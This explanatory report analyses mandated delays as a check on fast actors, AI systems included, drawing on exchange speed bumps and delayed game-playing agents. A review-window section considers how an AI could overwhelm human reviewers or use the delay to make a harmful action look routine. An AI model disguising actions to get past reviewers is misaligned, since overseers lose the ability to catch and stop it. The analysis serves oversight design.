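# Which Speed Advantages a Mandated Delay Can and Cannot Neutralize

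## Reaction, advance planning and parallel action: the arithmetic of a delay

A mandated delay is a wait that a rule or a system's design imposes between when an action is submitted and when it takes effect. A bank imposes one when it holds large transfers overnight, and so does an assembly whose votes take effect only a week later. The best-known examples come from stock exchanges, a few of which hold incoming orders for a fraction of a second to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders.

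Mandated delays attract interest wherever one party is much faster than the rest, and increasingly that party is software. It may be impossible to slow an AI system that somebody else runs, but the operators of the interfaces it acts through, such as payment networks and software registries, can slow those interfaces. An equal wait for everybody equalizes how many rounds of action each side gets, but it does not stop the faster party from arriving first. The usual argument for delays, that they put everybody on an equal footing, also leaves out advance planning and the number of actions a party can take at once.

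### Three speed advantages

Reaction latency is the time a party needs to notice an event and submit a response. When two contestants in a buzzer quiz both know the answer, the one with the shorter reaction latency gets to give it.

Advance planning means working out moves before they are needed, so that a party can submit them without further thought. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can step in as fast as any individual could. The company doesn't need to deliberate at that moment because it already did so over months or years, when it set up the procedures and incentives that put an employee there.

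Parallel action means acting through many channels at once. A channel is any route through which a party can act, such as an account, a machine or a connection. Someone who calls a busy ticket line from ten phones will probably get through sooner than someone with one phone, without dialling any faster. But ten channels are not equivalent to a mind that runs ten times faster. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person operating at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Parallel action saves the most time when the work splits into pieces that don't have to wait for each other.

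### The forms a delay can take

A uniform, or symmetric, delay adds the same fixed wait to every party's actions. If a postal service takes exactly one day to deliver each letter, the letter posted first still arrives first. An asymmetric delay applies to only some actions or parties. For example, a bank may hold an outgoing transfer overnight but let the customer cancel it immediately.

A random delay has an unpredictable length, drawn separately for each action or party, so a later action may take effect before an earlier one. Batching collects all the actions that arrive within an interval and treats them as simultaneous, just as letters posted at different times before the five o'clock collection all leave together.

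A rate limit, unlike a delay, caps the number of actions in a given time. The cap can apply to each channel separately or to all channels combined. If a bank limits cash machine withdrawals to 500 euros a day per card, a customer with four cards can take out 2,000 euros a day, but only 500 if the limit covers all four cards together.

*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) also classifies exchange delays as fixed or random and as symmetric or asymmetric. It expresses an order's arrival time as the trader's own latency plus the exchange's delay, which is most of the mathematics needed here.

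### One hour for everyone

Suppose an AI has a reaction latency of *r* = 0.01 seconds, thinks *k* = 1,000 times as fast as a person and has *n* = 1,000 channels. For a person, *r* = 10 seconds, *k* = 1 and *n* = 1. Both watch the same interface, and a rule makes every action wait *w* = 1 hour. Suppose also, for now, that each channel carries one action at a time, so the next can start only when the last has taken effect.

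**Cycle rate = 1 / (r + w)**, where r is a party's latency and w is the mandated wait. This is the number of rounds of observing, deciding and acting that the party completes per unit of time on one channel. With no delay, the AI completes 1,000 rounds for each one of the person's. With a one-hour delay, its cycle takes 3,600.01 seconds and the person's takes 3,610, so its lead falls to about 1.003 to 1, or roughly 720 rounds against 718 over thirty days. Even an instant reaction would hardly help the AI, because it would still have to wait the hour. A ten-second wait is enough to get most of this effect, cutting the lead to 2 to 1, because the lead depends on how long the wait is compared with the slower party's latency.

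Arrival time is reaction time plus the wait, or r + w. The AI's action takes effect 3,600.01 seconds after the event and the person's after 3,610. The AI is 9.99 seconds ahead, as it was with no delay, because the same wait is added to both times. A wait of a year would leave the same lead. If there is one prize and the first to arrive takes it, the AI still takes it, but an hour later than it would have without the delay.

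An AI that thinks k times as fast as a person gets k × w hours of thinking time from a delay of w hours. If k is 1,000 and the delay is one hour, the AI can do 1,000 hours of thinking at a person's pace, about 42 days' worth, while the person can do one. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's image of a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, which could watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet over several hours. A longer delay leaves the ratio of AI to human thinking time at 1,000 to 1 but widens the absolute gap, which is 999 hours for a one-hour delay.

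An action already in the queue is usually fixed, so the AI can use the hour to prepare its next move and its replies to whatever happens in the current round. Without a delay, the AI thinks for 0.01 seconds before each move. At 1,000 times human speed, that is equivalent to ten seconds of human thought, the same as the person spends, but the AI moves 1,000 times as often. Under the one-hour rule, it moves about as often as the person does, with the equivalent of 42 days of thought behind each move against the person's one hour. The delay has replaced an advantage in the number of moves with an advantage in preparation. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task. The extra weeks add little when a few minutes of thought exhaust the problem, but they may decide the outcome when finding a flaw would take a skilled person a month.

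Throughput is n / (r + w), where n is the number of channels, r is the reaction time and w is the mandated wait. With no delay, the AI's 1,000 channels could carry out 360 million actions an hour, a million times the person's 360. A one-hour wait reduces the AI to about 1,000 actions an hour and the person to just under one. The delay therefore removes the 1,000-fold advantage from faster reaction but leaves the 1,000-fold advantage from having more channels.

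| Wait for everyone | AI's lead in cycle rate | AI's lead in arrival | AI's thinking time during the wait | AI's actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 to 1 | 9.99 seconds | none | 360 million |
| 10 seconds | 2 to 1 | 9.99 seconds | 2.8 hours | 360,000 |
| 1 minute | 1.17 to 1 | 9.99 seconds | 17 hours | 60,000 |
| 1 hour | 1.003 to 1 | 9.99 seconds | 42 days | 1,000 |
| 1 day | 1.0001 to 1 | 9.99 seconds | 2.7 years | 42 |

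The last column assumes one action at a time per channel, but many real interfaces allow several to be pending at once. A person can post a second letter before the first arrives. If the AI may submit a new action every 0.01 seconds while earlier ones are still waiting, each action takes effect an hour late, but from the second hour on, actions take effect as fast as the AI submits them. The queue in each channel grows to the submission rate times the wait, here 360,000 pending actions. A delay therefore limits throughput only where the interface also limits how many actions a party may have pending. The delay still equalizes cycle rates for any plan in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

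### Delays that do change who arrives first

An asymmetric delay can reverse the order of arrival. If only the AI's actions are delayed, any delay longer than 9.99 seconds puts the person first. But the interface must then distinguish the AI's actions from the person's, or identify a kind of action that only the slower side has reason to use.

A random delay instead makes the order of actions depend partly on chance. If each action waits between zero and one hour, with every length equally likely, the AI's head start gives it almost no advantage, and it wins 50.3% of the races. But if the longest possible wait is only 20 seconds, it wins about 87%. The range of random waits therefore has to be long compared with the head start, and *Libra* (2019), a paper on fairer order-matching for exchanges, describes the resulting trade-off between fairness and normal operation. It also describes how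 a participant can game the scheme by sending many copies of the same order, so that the one with the shortest wait counts. With a one-hour maximum and one copy on each of its 1,000 channels, the AI loses about one race in 16,000.

Hour-long batches would put both parties in the same batch unless one batch closed in the 9.99 seconds between their orders, which has a chance of about 0.3%. Within a batch, the tie-breaking rule decides, and a draw that gives every order one ticket again favours the thousand channels. Quick reaction also keeps some value just before a batch closes, because the AI can act on news that breaks one second before the close and the person cannot.

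### How realistic the numbers are

Sources disagree about how fast machines think, or could think. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website of a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, argues from hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times. Even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This argument is about what is physically possible, not about existing systems.

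*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a far lower figure for the systems of its day. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence. At about 100 microseconds each, that makes 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. A chip can serve many requests during those 20 milliseconds, so on this account the systems could do a lot of work in parallel but were not especially fast at serial thought.

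The figure of 50 tokens a second is out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) gives more than 1,000 tokens a second for a small model, and Letem světem Applem's *OpenAI ukázalo nový GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim of up to 750 for GPT-5.6 Sol on special hardware. A comment under the clock-speed post equates 50 tokens with roughly 20 words and assumes that a quick typist writes one word a second. At that rate, 750 tokens a second is about 300 times the typist's speed. Typing speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, so the comparison is rough, but a factor of 1,000 does not look absurd.

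The reaction time of 0.01 seconds is harder to match to a current language model, since the lowest latency in the July 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was 0.35 seconds. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* explains that an AI agent plans, acts, checks and corrects through a series of calls to the model, and that the latencies add up because each call waits for the one before. Twenty calls at 0.35 seconds each take seven seconds, close to the person's ten. With advance planning, the AI avoids this delay by working out its reply beforehand and leaving a small, fast program to send it.

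Other values would change the numbers in the example but not the pattern. At 300 times human speed, the hour equals twelve and a half days of thought instead of 42, and the delay still doesn't change the ratio between the two sides.

### Changing the contest or opening a review window

Besides changing the contest between the parties, a delay can help by opening a review window, which is time for others to inspect a pending action and stop it. A one-hour delay is enough for a check that takes forty minutes, even if the AI is faster than the reviewer.

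Security engineers have a rule that a protection must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and respond to it. Winn Schwartau writes this as P > D + R. In his example, detecting a robbery at a jewellery shop and getting the police there takes 121 seconds. A plain window holds for almost none of that time, so the robbers get away, but a window that held for longer than 121 seconds would stop them. A mandated delay, like the stronger window, provides the protection time P.

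In its handbook on protecting nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that a barrier can slow an intruder before anyone notices him, but that only the delay after the first detection helps the response. Similarly, if nobody looks at the queue until the fifty-ninth minute, the one-hour wait leaves only one minute for review. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with an extreme instance. In February 2014 a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight, told ground control and landed in Geneva at 6:02 in the morning. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before eight on weekdays. An adversary who plans ahead can choose to act at such an hour.

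The person reviewing an AI's action during the delay must also be able to stop it, so cancellations must be exempt from the delay. Suppose every action has to wait an hour, and the reviewer submits a cancellation ten seconds after the AI's action enters the queue. If the cancellation also has to wait an hour, it will take effect ten seconds after the action does.

The number of actions to check also matters. If the AI submits 1,000 an hour and each check takes ten seconds, one reviewer can check 360 and the other 640 take effect unseen. Three reviewers could keep up. If a proper check takes five minutes, 84 reviewers are needed. Even five minutes may be too little, because the AI could put the equivalent of weeks of thought into making a harmful action look routine before submitting it.

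## Stock exchanges that slow down orders

Stock exchanges delay orders by a few thousandths of a second or less. Any benefit has to come from changing which trader gets a deal, not from giving a reviewer time to stop an order. Exchanges have tried uniform, asymmetric and random delays, and a few trading venues use batching. Uniform delays have done the least to change the race between traders. The best-known one, at the American exchange IEX, works only because one kind of order doesn't have to wait.

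### How a trader profits from an outdated quote

A quote is a standing offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price. Market makers are firms that post both kinds of quote, buying for slightly less than they sell for. The spread is the gap between the two prices. When several orders compete for one quote, most exchanges give it to the first to arrive.

Say a market maker offers 100 shares at $10.00 on each of two exchanges. A large purchase on the first exchange uses up the offers there, and buyers start bidding $10.05. The $10.00 offer on the second exchange is now out of date, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it. A fast trader who saw the same purchase sends an order to buy. If the order arrives before the cancellation, the trader buys the shares for $10.00, sells them for $10.05 and makes $5 without needing to know anything about the company.

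Zhu, in *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*, calls this latency arbitrage and the traders who do it quote snipers. Market makers widen their spreads to cover the losses they expect from sniping, so ordinary investors pay for them. Zhu cites an estimate by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill that snipers earned nearly $5 billion on the world's stock markets in 2018. Their London data showed about one race a minute for shares in the FTSE 100 index. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and three firms accounted for more than half of the wins and losses.

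Because the fastest trader takes the whole profit, even a tiny lead is worth paying for. Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* describes a company that spent $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York to save 3 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). By the time the cable was ready, microwave links were faster.

### IEX and the orders that do not wait

IEX, short for Investors Exchange, opened in 2013 as a private trading venue and became a public stock exchange in 2016. Traders' messages to and from its matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, travel through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds.

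On its own, the coil does not change who wins a race between two traders, because a uniform delay preserves the order in which their orders arrive. It also does not help a market maker cancel an outdated quote in time, because the cancellation goes through the coil too.

The protection comes from IEX's treatment of pegged orders. A pegged order has no fixed price, and the exchange's computer keeps repricing it to follow the best prices across the whole market, for example to the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. If the best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, a pegged order to buy at the midpoint is priced at $10.01. If prices elsewhere then drop to $9.98 and $10.00, the midpoint falls to $9.99. Without a delay, a sniper could sell to the pegged order at $10.01 before IEX had repriced it, then buy the shares back at $10.00.

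The coil of fibre delays the sniper's order by 350 microseconds. IEX receives the new prices from other exchanges without that delay and adjusts the pegged order immediately. By the time the sniper's order reaches the matching engine, the pegged order stands at $9.99 and the sniper can no longer profit from it. Because the delay slows incoming orders but not the exchange's own repricing, *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023), a review of the research, classes it as asymmetric in practice, although most people describe it as symmetric.

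Zhu found that trading costs, measured against the fair price at the time, fell across the market in August and September 2016, when IEX joined the national system that obliges exchanges to respect each other's best prices. Costs fell most for the shares that IEX traded most heavily, but quoted spreads barely moved. Hu, whose work Khapko and Zoican summarize, found tighter spreads after IEX became a public exchange, as did Chakrabarty, Huang and Jain in a study that Aramian and Comerton-Forde review.

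None of this evidence isolates the effect of the delay. The coil had been running since 2013, and the change in 2016 was to IEX's status, as Zhu acknowledges. IEX also brought in all the remaining shares, with ticker symbols from A to U, on a single day, so anything else that moved the market around that time could have contributed. IEX handled less than 2% of trading at the time, so a large effect on everybody else is a little surprising.

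Repricing pegged orders does not protect ordinary quotes. IEX goes further by computing a signal that predicts when a price is about to change for the worse. Some hidden orders then become harder to trade against. Peng, Guo and Meng use a statistical model to argue that both the fixed delay and the delay triggered by the signal are essential to reducing losses to better-informed traders. In data from early 2017, they found that IEX had some of the lowest such losses in the stocks of small and medium-sized companies, compared with nine other large American exchanges.

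In December 2019 IEX proposed to extend the idea to visible quotes through a new order type, D-Limit. According to IEX's description, reproduced by the broker Themis Trading, a D-Limit order behaves like any other visible quote except in the brief moments when the signal detects that the price is crumbling. The signal lets IEX act before the price has finished moving, which gives it the advantage of prediction as well as speed.

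### Why the copy at NYSE American did so little

In May 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed a small exchange in the New York Stock Exchange group to copy IEX's delay. The year before, the group had opposed IEX's application to become an exchange. The small exchange, renamed NYSE American, began delaying orders on 24 July.

The approval order in the Federal Register (2017) describes a very similar design. Software delayed incoming orders and cancellations by 350 microseconds and outgoing confirmations by another 350. The exchange repriced pegged orders without delay, as IEX did.

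The order also shows how an exchange can calculate how long such a delay should be. News of a price change at exchanges in Carteret, New Jersey, takes at least 185 microseconds to reach NYSE American's computers in Mahwah, and repricing took less than 100 more, so at best the exchange could finish repricing within 285 microseconds of the change. Without a delay, a sniper's order travelling just as fast would arrive after 185 microseconds, early enough to trade at the old price. The 350-microsecond delay held it until 535, which left the exchange a margin of 250 microseconds. The exchange needs some margin because real connections are slower than the theoretical minimum, and a sniper's connection may be faster than its own.

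Zhu compared roughly ten trading days on either side of the launch and found no significant change in most measures of trading. Zhu offers several possible reasons, but the regulatory documents contradict two of them.

The fastest traders could rent space for their computers beside the exchange's own, a service that IEX does not offer, but this did not let them escape the delay. Renting space shortened the cable, and the software then added its 350 microseconds to whatever time the cable took. The exchange told the SEC that the delay applied equally to all members and that nobody could bypass it by paying a fee, according to the Federal Register.

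Zhu also points to fees, saying that NYSE American pays market makers for their quotes and IEX doesn't. But according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE American LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2019), NYSE American by then charged both sides a flat fee, except that visible quotes were free. A commentary in Markets Media's *Is NYSE Bumping Up Its Listings?* (2017) had expected it to charge both sides from the start.

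Zhu also gives location as a possible explanation, since IEX chose 350 microseconds to suit its own site in Weehawken, but the margin of 250 microseconds makes that less likely. A more plausible explanation is that NYSE American, as Zhu reports, did not adopt IEX's method of detecting when a price is about to move. If Peng and his colleagues are right that the two delays work together, the fixed delay alone would have done less.

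Another explanation is the design itself. The delay protected pegged orders, which NYSE American kept hidden, but not visible quotes, because their owners had to send cancellations through the same delay. If most of the exchange's business came from visible quotes, the delay had little to protect. Before the launch, the exchange had also withdrawn a useful order type that lets market makers post a quote without any risk of accidentally accepting someone else's.

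In November 2019 NYSE (2019) announced that it would remove the delay to improve market quality. In its filing with the SEC, the exchange compared the first six months of 2017 with the 27 months after the delay began. The average quoted spread in its own listed shares widened from 208 to 292 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The number of shares available at its best prices fell from 2,762 to 1,197, and its market share fell from 12.1% to 11.5%.

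The exchange blamed the delay for its visible quotes getting worse. Its figures can't establish that, because it switched from floor-based to fully automated trading at the same time and did not compare its shares with shares unaffected by the changes. Its account of demand is more convincing. After two years, no company had shown interest in listing there because of the delay, and traders had not sent it more business.

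### Making only some orders wait

An exchange can protect visible quotes by delaying the orders that accept a quote while letting market makers cancel without waiting. In September 2015, the Toronto exchange TSX Alpha began holding incoming orders for a random 1 to 3 milliseconds, exempting those that added a large enough quote. A sniper who used to win by 10 microseconds now loses to any market maker who can react within the first millisecond. A market maker who is more than 3 milliseconds slower than the sniper still loses every time.

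But market makers can also use the head start against customers who aren't snipers. An investor who wants 3,000 shares might find 1,000 on offer at each of three exchanges, one of them Alpha. The orders at the other two exchanges fill immediately. The market maker on Alpha sees those trades, cancels its offer while the third order is waiting, and posts a higher price. The investor could send the Alpha order first and hold back the other two, but the delay is random, so no holding time reliably makes all three take effect together.

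Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that liquidity (how easily and cheaply people can trade) fell across the Canadian market after the change. According to Zhu, they attribute the fall to fast market makers gaining at the expense of other market makers. Anderson and colleagues at first found no effect on the market as a whole, but a later version of their paper found a neutral to slightly positive one. The earlier version also found, according to Khapko and Zoican, that frequent users of Alpha filled more of their orders, and in larger amounts.

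These findings are hard to reconcile partly because Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay. Aramian and Comerton-Forde point out that the new fees may have attracted orders from small investors, whom market makers like to trade with because such investors rarely know anything the market makers don't. Neither team's result therefore isolates the effect of the delay.

The evidence from Eurex, a German exchange, is more favourable. In June 2019 it began adding a delay of 1 or 3 milliseconds to orders that accept quotes in French and German share options. The French market regulator found narrower spreads and larger quantities on offer at Eurex for options that also traded at a rival, Euronext. Conditions at Euronext improved as well, although a theoretical model by Brolley and Cimon had predicted that snipers would move to the undelayed exchange and make trading there more expensive.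 For options that traded only on Eurex, the quoted spread narrowed, but the prices people paid did not improve significantly.

In 2016 Aquis, a European exchange, went further than a delay and barred firms trading on their own account from accepting quotes, which Aramian and Comerton-Forde liken to an infinite delay. According to a study by Qu that they review, spreads on Aquis fell by 11% and the quantity on offer at the best prices doubled. An exchange can impose such a ban because it knows who its members are and what business they are in.

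Nasdaq lets traders choose an order type that waits half a second and can trade only with other orders of the same type, so a sniper who wants to trade with one has to accept the same wait. In research that Zhu cites, Gonçalves, Kräussl and Levin found fewer very brief price crashes after Nasdaq introduced this order type.

Betting delays are longer. Betfair, an online exchange where customers bet against each other, holds new bets on horse races for several seconds. A study by Brown and Yang found that the delay protected slower bettors but that faster ones developed strategies to get around it. Even with a delay on new orders, a trader can post an order before news arrives, when the delay does no harm, and cancel it if the news is bad. If cancellations are exempt from the delay, a fast trader keeps its full speed advantage when cancelling.

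### An experiment on spending for speed

Exchanges rarely learn what traders spend on speed, so Khapko and Zoican built a small market in a laboratory. In September 2019, 56 management students at the University of Toronto played 32 rounds of trading in groups of three, except for two groups of four. The first four rounds were practice.

In each round, a computer acting as market maker mistakenly offered a prize worth 100 coins. The student whose order arrived first took the prize, unless the computer cancelled the offer before then. Students received 10 or 20 coins per round, which they could keep or spend on speed. A student who spent nothing had an average latency of 5 seconds. Spending everything cut the average to 2, 1.25 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the group's technology. Actual latency varied randomly around the average. Any delay the market imposed, which averaged 1, 3 or 5 seconds,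 was added to that latency.

| Delay | Who waited | Average share of coins spent on speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 75.0% |
| Fixed | Everyone | 75.1% |
| Random | Everyone | 71.1% |
| Fixed | Students only | 60.3% |
| Random | Students only | 58.7% |

A fixed delay for everyone did not change spending. Spending fell slightly under a random delay for everyone, but that drop could easily be due to chance. Delays that applied only to the students cut spending by about 20%, and adding two seconds to a fixed, students-only delay cut it by a further 8%.

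The mathematics explains both results. A student's chance of winning is

**P = e^(−m × w) × a / (A + m)**

where a is one divided by the student's average latency, A is the total of that figure for the whole group, m is the same figure for the computer and w is the wait that applies only to the students. The first factor is the chance that the computer does not cancel during the wait. If it doesn't, the race starts afresh among all of them, which gives the second factor. A uniform delay postpones the computer's cancellation too, so the first factor becomes 1 and the wait drops out of the formula.

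In a group of three students with the middle technology, where everybody spends everything, each student wins 31% of the time with no delay. A student who stops spending while the other two continue wins only 10% of the time, so speed is worth about 21 coins a round. If only the students wait 5 seconds, these chances fall to 11% and 4%, and speed is worth less than 8 coins but costs 10 or 20. Students still spent more than half of their coins under such delays, because they were racing each other as well as the computer.

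The researchers had predicted that random delays for everyone would increase spending, since a student whose rivals drew long waits would profit more from being quick. The data didn't show this, but with only 18 groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Students racing over seconds for gift cards also differ from firms that lay cables, but the finding on fixed uniform delays doesn't depend on who is playing, because the formula gives the same result for any prize and any speed.

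### Auctions every tenth of a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, each of which would fill its orders at a single price. If an auction takes place every 100 milliseconds, a trader with a lead of 100 microseconds benefits only when an auction closes during those 100 microseconds. For news that breaks at a random moment, the chance of that is 100 microseconds divided by 100 milliseconds, or 0.1%, whereas in continuous trading the same lead decides every race. Market makers also benefit, because one who needs 30 milliseconds to notice news and cancel a quote will do so before the auction about 70% of the time. In a continuous market, a sniper would nearly always trade against the old quote before the market maker could cancel it.

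Orders in the same auction compete on price. If a market maker's $10.00 offer is out of date and the shares are now worth $10.05, two snipers in one auction have to outbid each other, and most of the five cents goes to the market maker. Sending many copies of an order would help in a draw among tied orders, but it doesn't help here because nine bids at $10.02 lose to one at $10.03. A sniper with no rival can still buy at $10.00.

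The benefit shrinks quickly as the interval gets shorter. IntelligentCross, an American private trading venue that opened in 2018, matches some orders every millisecond and others every few hundred microseconds, according to Zhu. A lead of 100 microseconds matters in 10% of cases when the interval is one millisecond and in a third of cases when it is 300 microseconds.

Aldrich and López Vargas compared frequent auctions with continuous trading in a laboratory. Zhu reports that the auctions led to less sniping, less spending on speed and lower trading costs. Taiwan's stock exchange used to process orders in batches every few seconds, so a national market can evidently run this way, but the exchange switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

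### Random delays and duplicate messages

TSX Alpha delays orders by 1 to 3 milliseconds. If each order's delay is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, a sniper who is 100 microseconds ahead of a rival wins about 55% of their races. A sniper who is 10 microseconds ahead wins 50.5%, so spending millions to gain that lead would make little sense.

If every message draws its own random delay, a trader can gain an advantage by sending the same order more than once. Two copies against a rival's single message make three draws, each equally likely to be the shortest, so the sender wins two races in three. In general, n copies beat one message with probability n / (n + 1). Nine copies win 90% of the time and 99 copies 99%, even if the sender is no faster than the rival. The extra copies cost almost nothing unless the exchange charges for messages, because they go unfilled once the first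 has taken the quote.

If the rival also sends nine copies, the odds return to even and the exchange has to process 18 messages instead of two. Traders would then compete on the number of messages, with the same incentive to outdo each other that they had with cables. Market makers would also have less time to cancel their quotes, because a single order waits 2 milliseconds on average, while the quickest of nine copies gets through in about 1.2 milliseconds.

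The remedy is to draw one delay per trader and apply it to all of that trader's messages for the length of the race. Khapko and Zoican did this in their experiment, drawing one delay per student in each round. A trader's copies then arrive together and give no advantage, provided the exchange recognizes that they come from the same trader. A firm that sends its nine copies through nine apparently unrelated accounts gets nine draws and regains its 90%. Exchanges are in a fairly good position to prevent this because they deal only with registered members and the customers those members vouch for.

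### What regulators have allowed

The SEC has been wary of delays that openly favour one side. In February 2020 it rejected a plan by another exchange operator, Cboe, for a four-millisecond delay that would have exempted market makers' cancellations. Zhu reports that the SEC called the plan discriminatory and found too little evidence that it would benefit the market. NYSE American had already ended its delay, which by Zhu's account left IEX as the only American stock exchange that still delayed nearly everything. Aramian and Comerton-Forde's February 2023 list of exchanges with delays also includes Eurex and two Canadian exchanges, TSX Alpha and Aequitas NEO, all three of which delay only some orders.

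On 18 September 2025, the SEC let IEX extend its approach to options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares later at an agreed price. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) describes a very short delay on all incoming orders and quotes. During the delay, IEX updates its view of the market. Registered market makers can turn on a protection that uses this updated view to keep others from trading with them at outdated prices.

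IEX's delay shields market makers from snipers, as Cboe's plan would have. Under Cboe's plan, though, market makers would have had to notice the change and cancel in time, so the faster ones would have escaped more often. At IEX, the exchange's computer responds to the change for them, so a slow market maker can have the same protection as a fast one.

The new market also reduces the advantage of joining a queue early. When several quotes offer the same price, IEX will mostly divide an incoming order among them in proportion to their size, with some priority for ordinary customers and designated market makers. But when two traders race to accept the same quote, the one whose order arrives first still gets it, provided the exchange hasn't moved the price.

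## Game-playing AI limited to human reaction times

Researchers who build game-playing programs have tested how well the programs play at human speed. They delayed strong programs by about a quarter of a second, roughly a person's reaction time, and compared them with good human players. Stock exchanges can change which trader wins a race, but they can't show how well the fastest trader would do at a slower trader's speed.

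The experiments delayed only the program. Unlike a uniform delay, this can make the program's reaction time match a person's, so the results show how much of its advantage remains without faster reactions.

The experiments date from 2018 to 2022, so their scores don't show how well current AI would play. The experiments are more useful for showing how a program makes up for a delay and when it can't.

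### Super Smash Bros. Melee

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second, so each frame lasts about 17 milliseconds. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes AI agents that learned to play the game and reacted in two frames, or 33 milliseconds. People take more than 200 milliseconds to react, and this gap was the main criticism of the agents. The agents were still fairly strong with a delay of two or four frames, but they got much worse at around six to ten frames (100 to 167 milliseconds), which is still faster than a person.

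In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) queued each action so that it took effect a fixed number of steps after the agent chose it. Delays of up to 333 milliseconds lowered the agents' scores on five of six Atari games, with mixed results on the sixth, Ms. Pacman.

A delayed action takes effect in a different situation from the one the agent observed when choosing it. A Melee character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or reeling from a hit, and the best action depends on the state. The agent has access to its own queue of pending actions, so in principle it could learn what to do in every case, but with 30 possible actions, a queue of six can hold 729 million different sequences.

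Firoiu and colleagues therefore added a second neural network, which predicts the next state of the game from the current state and the next action in the queue. With six actions pending, the agent runs this network six times:

**s₁ = P(s₀, a₀), s₂ = P(s₁, a₁), … s₆ = P(s₅, a₅)**

Here s₀ is the state the agent sees now, a₀ to a₅ are its pending actions, oldest first, and P is the predicting network. The result, s₆, is a forecast of the game state when the agent's new action will take effect. The agent then acts as if it were already in that state. It doesn't have to work out a response, because it learned a policy in training, which is a rule for turning states into actions.

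People also use prediction to make up for delay. Firoiu and colleagues cite evidence that the brain perceives a moving object slightly ahead of where the eyes last saw it, which helps explain how a tennis player with ordinary reactions can return a serve.

The final test was against Professor Pro, then the best player in the UK and 41st in the world.

| Delay | Prediction | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
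|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | None | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | Full | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | Full | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Agents without a delay had already beaten professionals, so slowing them to human reaction times removed their superiority, and prediction restored part of it. The better evidence that prediction helped comes from games between agents that all had a delay of 200 milliseconds. Agents that predicted the full delay beat those that predicted half of it or none by a wide margin. The match results alone are weak evidence, because all five wins would have gone to the predicting agents about 15% of the time even if prediction had made no difference.

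An agent can predict what follows from the present state, such as the path of a character in mid-jump, but not what the opponent is about to decide. Suppose an attack lands 100 milliseconds after it begins. An agent that reacts in 33 milliseconds can see the attack start and dodge. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the agent escapes only if it chose to dodge before the attack began. If the opponent randomly attacks half the time, no forecast made before that choice will be right more than half the time.

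Predicting across a longer delay also takes more computing. At 300 milliseconds, the 2018 agent could not predict fast enough to keep up with the game.

### Capture the Flag

Delayed agents did much better in a team game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag home, and tagging an opponent sends them back to base. The map changes from match to match, so memorizing it doesn't help.

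These first agents had no added delay. They took an average of 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag after an opponent came into view, while people took 559. The agents hit on 80% of their attempts, compared with 48% for people. A pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than people.

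Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Capture the Flag*, then trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. If that delay adds to the earlier 258 milliseconds, these agents needed about 525 milliseconds to attempt a tag, close to the human figure. Strong human players won 21% of their games against them, and intermediate players won 12%. The delay probably weakened the agents, because no all-human team beat a team of two agents in the 2018 tournament, but they kept most of their advantage.

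The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, so they no longer had an advantage in tagging. But they picked up, recovered and captured flags more often, which depends largely on being in the right place beforehand. For example, they learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which does not need quick reactions. They learned such habits over about 450,000 five-minute training games, equivalent to more than four years of continuous play. In this report's terms, this is advance planning, which a delay during the match doesn't affect.

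People could exploit the agents' habits when the map stayed the same. In the 2018 study, two professional game testers played repeatedly on one complicated map against agents with no delay. They learned which routes the agents preferred, drew maps and talked to each other during play. After six hours, they were winning consistently, but they won only 25% of games when the map changed every game. On the fixed map, the agents' fast reactions did not stop opponents who had learned their habits, and the agents could not change those habits because they were no longer learning.

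### Gran Turismo Sophy

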